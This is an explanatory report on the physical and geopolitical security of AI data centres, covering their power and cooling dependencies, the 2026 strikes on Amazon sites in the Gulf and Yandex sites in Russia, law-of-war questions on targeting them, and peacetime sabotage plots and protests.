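# Physical and geopolitical security of data centres that host AI workloads

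## What a data centre site is and what threatens it

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Banks, hospitals, phone networks and most online services depend on data centres. In the 2020s companies began to build a far larger and denser kind to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists the same five main parts for both kinds: computing hardware, storage, network equipment, power and cooling.

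Security specialists classify harm to a site by whether it affects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay unaltered) or availability (services stay up). A flood threatens availability but has little effect on confidentiality, while a spy who copies a file breaches confidentiality without interrupting services. A site that keeps running through every power cut may therefore still be poor at keeping secrets.

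### From the fence to the rack

Electricity usually arrives from the grid at a substation, where transformers lower its voltage. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the path. The current passes through switchgear and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries with converters, before reaching the server cabinets, called racks. There, power supplies and regulators reduce the voltage to less than one volt for the chips. Standby generators, usually diesel, sit outside the building. When the grid fails, the batteries take over immediately and power the computers until the generators are running. If the generators do not start, the computers stop when the batteries are empty.

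Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. In July 2024, a fault on a single transmission line led data centres there to shift about 1.5 gigawatts of demand from the grid to their own backup power. A similar fault in July 2026 took more than 3 gigawatts off the grid. The switch protects the computers, but the sudden loss of demand raises the voltage for everyone else in the region.

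Nearly all the electricity that reaches a chip becomes heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant flows through cold plates, metal blocks that sit on the chips, and carries the heat to a distribution unit. A second loop takes it to chillers, cooling towers or fan-driven dry coolers, which release it outdoors. If the coolant stops, the chips heat up quickly. The modelling paper *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a heat capacity of 12,000 joules per degree for eight AI chips with their surrounding metal and water. If each chip gives off a kilowatt, the unit warms by 8,000 ÷ 12,000, or two thirds of a degree, every second. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives normal working temperatures of about 50 to 72 °C, and says one older Nvidia chip starts to slow itself down at about 85 °C. At that rate, the chips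 would go from working temperature to 85 °C in somewhere between 20 seconds and a minute, so the pumps need backup power as much as the servers do. A fault farther from the chips, such as at a chiller, allows more time because the water already in the pipes has to warm up first.

Data enters and leaves the site through fibre-optic cables, which run through underground chambers to a meet-me room, where telecoms companies connect their networks to each other and to the site. If these links fail, the computers keep running but nobody can reach them. *Data Centre Security*, written by two British government agencies and distributed by techUK, cites Meta's outage in October 2021, when a misconfigured piece of network equipment took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for more than six hours. Engineers could not repair the fault remotely and had to travel to the data centres.

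To reach a server, a person passes through the perimeter, the building, the data hall and the locked rack. The company that runs the building often has few staff of its own on site, so most of the people inside may be customers' engineers, guards, cleaners and maintenance contractors. The agencies advise owners to vet contractors as strictly as employees. The agencies also single out the building management system, the computer that controls ventilation, power and fire equipment, because anyone who disrupts it can cause an outage without touching a server. If staff cannot get to a site, it keeps running until something needs repair.

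### Regions, zones, operators and tenants

Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, plan for the loss of whole buildings. A region is a provider's group of data centres in one geographic area, sold as a single location. Each region contains availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, gives each zone separate generators and cooling equipment and aims to supply it from separate substations, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. Zones are up to about 100 kilometres apart. Light in glass fibre makes the round trip in roughly a millisecond, so changes to a customer's data in one zone can be copied to another almost instantly. In Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions*, the AWS executive Peter DeSantis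 gives a round trip of about one millisecond as the target and objects to how two rivals define their zones. Because definitions differ, the separation between zones can vary by provider.

Distance helps zones fail independently, which makes losing them together much less likely. If two zones each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail that day is one in a million. If both also depend on a substation that fails one day in ten thousand, they fail together about a hundred times as often, and adding a third zone on the same substation would not help. The shared causes of failure that AWS says its engineers try to design out include power and water failures, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. AWS does not list deliberate attacks on several buildings, such as Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in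 the Gulf in March 2026.

A data centre's operator, which runs the building, is often a different company from the tenant, which runs computers or workloads in it. In colocation, the tenant rents space, power and cooling from the operator for its own machines. Colocation and service providers used 144 of the 416 terawatt-hours that data centres consumed worldwide in 2024, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The operator normally guards the perimeter and the hall. Tenants can add protection around their own racks, but people they don't know may be authorised to stand a metre away, and they must largely trust the operator to be diligent.

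A single site can involve three companies. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the infrastructure company Crusoe constructed the buildings, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A failure by any of the three can hurt the other two.

### How AI sites differ

The most obvious difference is size. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the capacity of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, tracked 99 of them in late 2026. It estimated that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which is the capacity for computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

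Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the Indiana campus has 18 working buildings, a power capacity of 1,037 megawatts and a capital cost of $39.3 billion. Amazon owns the chips there and the AI company Anthropic uses them. The Abilene campus had reached eight buildings, 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion by November, or $3.9 billion a building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). These figures are approximate, and Epoch AI reckons that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The power figures are for capacity, and sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

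Outsiders' ability to make such estimates is itself relevant to security. They can recognise most AI sites from above by their rows of cooling units, generators and large substation, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains with annotated photographs.

AI racks draw much more power than conventional ones. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) gives a range of 30 to 250 kilowatts per AI rack and treats liquid cooling as a requirement above 100. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) puts next-generation racks at up to 130 kilowatts, nearly 19 times the 2021 level, and cites projections of 500 to 600. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks already draw 190 to 230. New Carlisle is an exception because Amazon cools it with air. A liquid-cooled site's outdoor equipment determines whether it also depends on a water supply. Zhang and colleagues calculate that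 systems with cooling towers consume 0.38 to 2.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, depending on climate and coolant temperature. A 100-megawatt site at full load would therefore consume 0.9 to 6.3 million litres a day. Dry coolers consume no water, but they need warmer coolant or more electricity in hot places.

Density also makes an AI hall hard to replace, since many older halls lack the wiring and pipework for its racks. The contents cost more than the building. Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and network equipment, especially accelerators, the specialised chips that do the AI calculations. Clancy and Naugle count these chips among the scarce inputs that limit a country's AI capacity and that an adversary might try to cut off. Electrical equipment is also in short supply, and Song and colleagues report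 that delivery times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

An attacker may want to copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, rather than switch the site off. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. Lee adds that a thief can study stolen weights for weaknesses or alter a copy so that it gives biased answers.

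How much an outage matters depends on the work in progress. Training, the process that produces the weights, occupies thousands of accelerators for days or months, but it can pause. The software regularly saves a copy of the half-finished model, called a checkpoint, and resumes from the latest one after an interruption. With hourly checkpoints, a power cut sets training back by at most an hour of work plus the time the site is down. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is harder to interrupt. Mughees and colleagues point out that operators generally cannot delay individual requests without breaking their promises on response time. Song and colleagues report that interruptible work such as pre-training justifies paying less than a tenth as much for electricity as on-demand services do. This may be one reason why backup generators at the largest AI sites increasingly fall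 short of peak demand, as Epoch AI has found.

Still, training has its own weakness, because its chips work in lockstep and a fault in one part can hold up all the rest. A press report quoted in OODA Loop's *At Amazon's Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I* describes the fibre at New Carlisle as joining every chip into one giant machine. A live service can move to another site that has a copy of the model and spare accelerators, but a training run that fills a whole campus has no comparable site to move to.

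### Threats and risk

The threats fall into three families, with some overlap: people, nature and technical failure, and states.

People can harm a site in all three ways. An employee or contractor with legitimate access may copy weights or tamper with a server, and an outsider may set fire to a generator yard. In *Terrorism Threat to Data Centres* (2026), the British terrorism reinsurer Pool Re finds a "realistic possibility" that terrorists would want to attack data centres in the UK. Pool Re considers it highly likely that any such attack would come from one person or a small cell using simple means, such as fire or a vehicle. In the techUK guide, the British agencies advise owners to deter, detect and delay attackers who use force, so that guards or police arrive before the loss occurs. Delay does little against an undetected spy, so against stealth they recommend barriers, access control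 and detection as close as possible to what a spy might steal.

Storms, floods, heat, fires, worn-out parts and human error mainly threaten availability. They can also damage integrity if a sudden power loss corrupts stored data. An evacuation may leave a hall temporarily unguarded.

Unlike private attackers, states can use military force, as in the Gulf, and have jurisdiction, or legal authority, over sites, companies and people. Russia's security service, for example, can compel companies to hand over data stored in the country and may forbid them to tell the data's owner. States also recruit insiders and interfere with suppliers, methods that overlap with those of the first family. The British agencies ranked disruptive attacks on data centres as less likely than attempts to acquire or degrade data, but they wrote before the strikes of 2026. That ranking no longer looks reliable for a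 site within range of a hostile state's drones.

Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its consequence, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing a $3.9 billion building gives an expected loss of $3.9 million a year, while a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million outage gives $500,000. Multiplying ignores the difference between one ruinous loss and many small ones that add up to the same amount. It is also less reliable for deliberate attacks, because their likelihood is not a stable frequency and depends on what an attacker wants, can do and expects to find. The agencies therefore judge threats by intent and capability before they estimate likelihood.

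No single kind of evidence covers all these risks. Incident records cover past events that the victims disclosed. Hazard models estimate floods and heatwaves rarer than those on record. Laboratory tests show what an attacker with access to the hardware could do, while strategic and engineering analyses and expert threat models cover attacks that nobody has yet seen. Legal documents set out what a state may demand, and audits record which protections were in place at the time of the audit.

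## Drone and missile attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The Stack, a technology news site, described the Gulf strikes as apparently the first physical attack on a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud services. Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host US bases after American and Israeli strikes killed its leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. By mid-October, drones or missiles had also damaged data centres in Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia.

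### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

AWS has one region in the UAE, with three availability zones, and another in Bahrain. The timed notices that AWS (2026) posted on its public status feed are the most detailed record of what happened to the two regions.

At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March, drones struck an AWS data centre in the UAE, in the zone labelled mec1-az2 (zone 2), and started a fire. Firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the generators while they put it out, so backup power could not keep the data centre running. AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power. Its first notice, about 20 minutes after the strike, gave no cause, and for nearly five hours it described the problem as a power fault. AWS initially called the drones "objects" and took a day and a half to confirm what they were.

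At this stage the region's design worked. AWS steered traffic to the other two zones, and applications that customers had spread across zones kept running. But some region-wide commands failed because one zone was unavailable, and high demand for spare machines in the surviving zones lengthened waiting times.

Zone 3 lost power too, at about 06:00 UTC on 2 March, seventeen and a half hours after the first strike. AWS later said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE. It gives a time only for the first strike, though press accounts often date both to 1 March.

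Losing zone 3 after zone 2 did far more damage to services than losing zone 2 alone, because AWS had built S3, its file storage service, to survive the loss of one zone. S3 ran normally without zone 2 but began to fail when zone 3 also went down. In a simplified example of such a design, a provider treats a file as two numbers and stores one in the first zone, the other in the second and their sum in the third. It can recover the file from any two zones, but a single zone holds only half the file or a sum from which the provider cannot work out the two numbers. Real storage systems use more complex codes, but they also need a minimum number of pieces to recover a file.

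Machines already running in zone 1 should have been unaffected, according to AWS, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. The web console and command-line tools, which customers would have used to move their work elsewhere, were also failing. On 3 March, w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reported that at least 25 AWS services were disrupted and 34 degraded. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down, and the bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming AWS. By then AWS had changed S3's software so that customers could save and retrieve new files, but access to older files depended on repairs to the buildings.

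AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, "in some cases", water damage from firefighting. According to its notices, the impact in zone 2 was followed by a fire and then a deliberate power cut. The notices do not give the order of events in zone 3. AWS also did not say which building had water damage or how many servers each cause destroyed, so outsiders cannot tell whether blast, heat, smoke or water caused most of the lasting damage.

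A drone came down close to an AWS building in Bahrain, and one zone there failed within minutes of the UAE's zone 3. The rest of the Bahrain region kept working for about a month, during which AWS urged customers to copy their data elsewhere.

On 1 April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations. IBTimes India reported that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecoms company, which hosts infrastructure linked to AWS. If that is right, Iran disrupted AWS by striking another company's building. AWS has not confirmed the details of any strike that month, but it later said that a second zone had failed in April and that the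 whole region had then become unavailable.

On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. BTW Media reported that neither Amazon nor the Bahraini or US authorities had confirmed this. Amazon's Bahrain region was already down, so an outage could not be used to confirm the claim. Capacity, a trade publication, reports that an Oracle data centre in Dubai was hit before July.

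AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time. On 1 March it expected repairs to take hours, on 2 March at least a day, and on 30 April several months. On 15 September it told customers that it could not restore anything that existed only in the UAE's zone 2 or only in the Bahrain region. It wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Two zones failed in each region, but AWS has not explained why Bahrain lost the data in all its zones when the UAE had so far lost the data in only one.

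Most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the two failures, while those in the UAE had less than a day. AWS has not said how many customers lost data or how much. In *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026), the software company Elastic, an AWS tenant, reported that it still could not reach its customers' systems in Bahrain on 21 September and advised those customers to assume that the region would be unavailable for the foreseeable future.

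AWS's public log has large gaps. On 3 March AWS began sending updates directly to affected customers, and it posted nothing more publicly until 30 April, so it published no notice of the second Bahrain failure when it happened. In September it listed the UAE's zone 1 among the affected zones, although that zone had worked normally in March. Either later damage went unreported or zone 1 depended on its neighbours more than the early notices suggested. As of mid-November, the log had no newer notice on either region.

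### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites, some of them in central Kyiv, during much of September and early October. Meduza reported on 8 October, in the explainer *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*, that strikes since late September had damaged or destroyed the data centres of at least eight companies, including the communications companies Cosmonova and Datagroup. Russia's Defence Ministry called the campaign a "forced digital detox", so the data centres were almost certainly the intended targets.

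Less is public about these attacks than about those in the Gulf. The count of eight companies comes from a Telegram post by the Russian outlet Agentstvo. Several companies often share a colocation site, so the number of buildings could be smaller. A country at war has good reason to hide capacities, outage times and data losses, since the attacker could use them to decide whether to strike again.

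Ukraine responded with drone attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, a cloud business and many everyday apps. The drones hit three of its six Russian data centres in four days, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports the size of the Kaluga site. The figures for Vladimir come from The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*, which took them from the Kyiv Post.

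| Site | Struck | Reported size | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, Ryazan region | Night of 7–8 October | Tens of thousands of servers | Fire, complete shutdown |
| Kaluga | By 9 October | Designed for 63 MW and over 3,800 racks, with a 49 MW grid connection | Several modules disabled |
| Vladimir | Night of 10–11 October | 40 to 50 MW, up to 2,880 racks | Complete shutdown |

These sites are small compared with the newest AI campuses. Their power works out to roughly 14 to 17 kilowatts a rack, well below the range for AI racks, so they were mostly ordinary cloud data centres that also housed some AI machines. Sasovo held Lyapunov and Chervonenkis, two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* places the third at one of the other sites. All three use Nvidia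 A100 chips, an older American design that sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. According to the article, the loss is likely to set back Russian AI but have little effect on the global race, in which Russia is far behind.

Yandex Cloud's availability zone at Sasovo began to fail at about 1:31 a.m. on 8 October. Yandex moved work to its other sites but then had to limit the creation of new machines, as in the UAE. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the network monitor NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal. Users first had trouble with Yandex's file storage and documents, and the problems then spread to its email and to Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon, T-Bank and the classified-advertising site Avito. Meduza suggests that the attempt to redistribute capacity may have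 caused some of the later failures.

The strike on Vladimir disrupted more than 80 services, including the interface through which other companies use Yandex's language model. Yandex then put its cloud into emergency mode. It called the remaining configuration unstable and recommended that customers use any other disaster recovery plan they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). The three sites are roughly 200 to 360 kilometres apart on a map, much farther than AWS's zones, but all were within range of the same drones.

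Customers' data may have fared better than the machines. Yandex said in 2019 that it copies files in its cloud storage across several data centres. But customers who rent virtual machines have to arrange their own backups, and Meduza notes that some may not have done so.

According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), investigators at T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, found that soot from the fires had damaged Yandex's servers. Yandex's halls use direct free cooling, in which fans pass outside air over the servers. While the sites burned, that air carried soot into the racks and caused widespread short circuits. All three supercomputers reportedly stopped, and cleaning the servers could take up to half a year. The mechanism is plausible, since soot can conduct electricity and corrode metal. It would mean that a fire could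 ruin equipment in rooms it never reached. A hall cooled by closed water loops would draw in less smoke. But UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet summarising someone else's investigation, and in the first days Yandex had not said whether the supercomputers were damaged or, as is also possible, had stopped only because they lost power or cooling.

Ukraine very likely meant to hit the data centres, though this was less clear from the first strike alone. The Sasovo data centre, which was hit first, stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. In *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, the Kyiv Independent could not establish at the time whether the drones were meant for the factory, the data centre or both. Later that day, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russia kept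 hitting Ukraine's data centres and that Ukraine was responding "in mirror-like fashion". Two more Yandex sites, neither at Sasta, were hit within three days. The Vladimir attack also damaged electrical substations and cut power, heat and water in parts of the city, so the grid may have been a target there too.

In the week after the Vladimir attack, Ukraine hit an unfinished data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports serious damage at all three Yandex sites. Yandex may not rebuild them as they were. Meduza compares Yandex to the online retailer Wildberries, which moved its stock into smaller warehouses after Ukraine struck its large ones.

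### Iran's reasons and threats

In April, the Revolutionary Guards said that they were aiming at data centres that supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards described the July attack as retaliation for US strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin in south-western Iran. Unlike the reason given in April, this one does not depend on what the computers do and would apply to almost any American asset.

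Iran has threatened more targets than it has attacked. In late March the Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including large US technology companies and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple among the companies they threatened. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI or data companies that aid attacks on Iran. He said Iran was creating a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who did, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Iran's security chief said data centres and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if fighting resumed.

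Iran has singled out Stargate UAE, OpenAI and G42's project on a campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* ("The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure"), a commentary from Iran's Mehr News Agency, puts the cost of the project's first phase at nearly $30 billion and notes that the site is near Al Dhafra air base, which hosts American forces. It mainly argues that a data centre loses civilian immunity once its computing power serves both economic and military purposes. The UAE is considering spreading the campus across the country, but the commentary objects that the facilities already built cannot be moved.

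These statements are good evidence of intent, and the March strikes proved that Iran has the means. Estimating the probability of an attack on a particular site is much harder. Nobody had attacked a hyperscaler's data centre in war before March 2026, yet the risk in the Gulf was clearly not zero. In October, Ukraine hit half of Yandex's Russian sites in four days, but that rate is no use for estimating the risk to a site in Ohio, or even to Yandex's other three sites a month later. Counts of successful strikes also leave out failed attacks. Russia's Defence Ministry said that it shot down 479 drones over 16 regions and Crimea on the night of the Vladimir strike, but did not indicate how many were heading for data centres.

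Investors have so far tolerated the danger. EnterpriseAM reported in late October that construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the main treaty on what an army may attack. Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

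Attacks must also be proportionate under Article 51. An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker should expect harm to civilians and civilian property that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain are parties to the treaty. Iran and the United States signed but never ratified it, though most lawyers regard these rules as customary law that binds every state.

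A commercial data centre is civilian by nature, so the case for attacking it normally rests on its use. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, was written by a group of lawyers at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. According to the manual, computer infrastructure that serves both civilian and military users is a military objective, and the law sets no minimum military share. Under this approach, a data hall would probably be a military objective even if only 20 of its 1,000 racks processed drone video for an army and the rest served banks, shops and hospitals. The manual compares networks to roads. An army that cannot tell which road an enemy column will take may treat every road the column is reasonably likely to use as a military objective.

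On that reasoning, Iran's claim about military and intelligence work would, if true, satisfy the first condition, but it is difficult to prove for a particular building. The US military runs AI models on AWS's cloud. However, AWS has regions all over the world, including separate ones in the United States for American government work, so a contract with the company does not show which data halls are used for military work. Under Article 52, attackers must also presume, in cases of doubt, that a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian. A list of 18 companies cannot meet this standard, because each object must be assessed separately, and a company's property does not all become a target because of who owns it.

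The second condition depends on what the attack would achieve. If a military customer's software moves to another region within seconds, destroying the data hall gains the attacker little. The advantage is greater if the software cannot move, for example because it needs scarce chips or has to run close to the front. Iran's claimed missile strike in July is hard to justify on this ground, since AWS's Bahrain region had been out of service for months. Iran could argue that the strike prevented repairs, but it would then have to show that the repaired site would have served military operations.

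Lawyers also disagree about the broader question of economic targets. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* counts objects that sustain a war effort, such as an important source of export revenue, as potential military objectives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many lawyers reject this reading and require a closer link to military action. The American position would make it easier to justify attacks on a cloud region that supports an enemy's economy. The narrower reading would protect a data centre that only earns money or keeps shops open, including one owned by an American company.

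For mixed sites, lawyers disagree most about proportionality. One view is that once a building is a military objective, damage to it does not count as civilian harm, so the attacker weighs only deaths, injuries and damage to other property. The ICRC argues that the loss of the building's civilian functions must count too. The first view makes many attacks on data centres look proportionate, because few people may die in a hall with a small night crew. Yandex, for example, reported no casualties at Vladimir. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker must also weigh foreseeable effects on hospitals, payments and emergency services. Both views would count a foreseeable injury caused by a failure at a hospital. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* group did not count mere inconvenience, such as a music app that stops working, as civilian harm.

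A majority of the same group thought that data is not an "object" in the treaty's sense. The lawyers were writing about hacking, but a missile can also erase data. On the majority's view, the files that AWS could not recover would count in the calculation only if their loss caused physical harm. The ICRC has warned that this view leaves essential civilian records, such as medical and tax files, with too little protection.

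Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so neither Russia nor Ukraine may attack a civilian data centre in retaliation for an attack on its own. Zelenskyy's "mirror-like" response would be lawful only if each Yandex site met the ordinary test for a military objective. Ukraine could cite military or security-service use of Yandex's systems, if it has evidence of any, and, at Sasovo, the factory next door. The factory's military work would not make the data centre a military objective, but damage to the data centre might be incidental to an attack on the factory, and the lawfulness of that attack would then depend on proportionality. The same approach applies to Stargate UAE, where the use of the computers matters more than the distance from an air base.

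The treaty also places duties on both sides before any strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm. Where two targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least, which might be the military customer's own headquarters or communications link. As far as feasible, the defending state must protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the dangers of military operations. This gives a government that rents commercial cloud capacity for its armed forces a reason to put that work in separate buildings, away from banks and hospitals.

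## Records of sabotage, theft and insider access in peacetime

Outside war zones, most evidence about attacks on data centres comes from courts, police and the press. Few of the known cases involve a working data centre, and the best documented of those ended before any explosion took place.

### The 2021 plot against an Amazon data centre

In January 2021 Seth Aaron Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, told a confidential FBI source over the messaging app Signal that he planned to blow up an Amazon data centre. He later sent the source a list of addresses and showed him a hand-drawn map of a building on Smith Switch Road in Ashburn, Virginia, with routes in and out, according to Loudoun Now's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty in Ashburn Data Center Attack Plot* (2021). In late March the source introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. On 8 April Pendley loaded what he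 believed were bombs into his car, and agents arrested him. The devices were inert, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. He pleaded guilty to maliciously attempting to destroy a building with an explosive.

Pendley believed that the FBI and the CIA used the servers. He wanted to provoke "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would turn Americans against it, and he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". Loudoun Now traces that figure to a marketing phrase that county leaders had used for decades about the internet traffic passing through the area. Even if the phrase were accurate, it would describe all the county's data centres, and wrecking one building in a region with several availability zones would have done far less damage.

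Pendley admitted the plan in his plea, so the case is solid evidence of intent. It is much weaker evidence of capability, because the FBI supplied the devices and nobody knows whether he could have found real explosives or got them past the fence. The FBI credited a tip from a concerned citizen, so the site's defences were never tested.

### Attacks on the power supply

A data centre may depend on a substation outside its fence, where its guards can't protect it. On 21 June 2026, according to prosecutors, 23-year-old Xander McLendon broke into a substation in Mesa, Arizona, and tried to attach a home-made bomb to a circuit breaker. The substation serves data centres at a local technology park. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports that the explosion burned him badly and that he called the emergency services. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*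 puts the damage at $148,000. McLendon's trial is due in March 2027. The authorities have not announced a motive, so it is unclear whether he was targeting the data centres, the utility or something else.

The damage in Berlin was far greater. On 3 January 2026, arsonists used several incendiary devices on a cable bridge near the Lichterfelde power plant, destroying or damaging five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables, according to heise online's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage*. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power, many of them until 7 January. A data centre in the area would probably have needed fuel deliveries, since operators commonly store only enough diesel for one to three days.

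A far-left group called Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed the attack in a letter that the authorities consider authentic. Its writers condemned AI's energy use and urged others to sabotage data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. They also listed power grids, villas, yachts and golf courses as targets, and the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) summarises their aims as striking at capitalism and reducing pollution. The known victims were ordinary electricity customers, so the case is best counted as an attack on the grid with a partly anti-AI motive. People claiming to be the group's founders then disowned the attack in another letter, and nobody has been able to verify who wrote any of these texts. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, according to DW (2026).

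One person can blow up a transformer without help from an organisation or a state. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that an engineer named Karasev admitted damaging electrical equipment in California with home-made explosives in December 2022 and January 2023. He received a 10-year sentence. His case has no known connection to data centres.

Some data centre companies are now building their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). This lets them guard the transformers themselves, but the power lines that feed the substations still cross miles of open country.

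### Protests at working and unfinished sites

In August 2025 members of the Dutch group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") climbed onto the roof of a working Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. They were protesting against the storage of Israeli military data there, according to Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use*. They lit flares while others blocked access to the site. Data centre roofs often hold cooling equipment, so a saboteur who got that far could do real damage without reaching the servers.

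Data centre building sites have had more trouble. In Amsterdam, the British company Pure Data Centres is building three 85-metre towers for Microsoft, with a planned capacity of 78 megawatts. In July 2026, Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide, acetic acid, salt and paint at the foundations, hoping to corrode the steel in the concrete. Pure said the work continued unaffected, according to CNews' *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой, чтобы ускорить коррозию арматуры* (2026).

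On 6 November Geef Tegengas led a much larger intrusion at the same site. Protesters scaled the fence with ladders and cut an opening for the others (Africanews, *Netherlands*, 2026). Some climbed a crane. Police detained 150 to 200 people (Corder and Naishadham, *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, 2026). Officers had already confiscated break-in tools from protesters, and later found items among the protesters' belongings that they suspected came from the site (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*).

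An unfinished data centre has no customers to cut off and no data to steal, so a break-in usually causes delay and repairs. An intruder who goes unnoticed could do more lasting harm by studying the layout or tampering with cabling before the cameras and locks are in place. In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), the British government's National Protective Security Authority advises companies to plan security from the design stage and to keep sensitive drawings off public planning websites.

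### Violence and threats against people

In early April 2026 someone fired at least 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No data centers". Gibson had publicly backed a $500 million data centre in his district, which a city commission had just approved. He and his eight-year-old son were at home but unhurt. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" but named no suspect or motive at the time, according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*.

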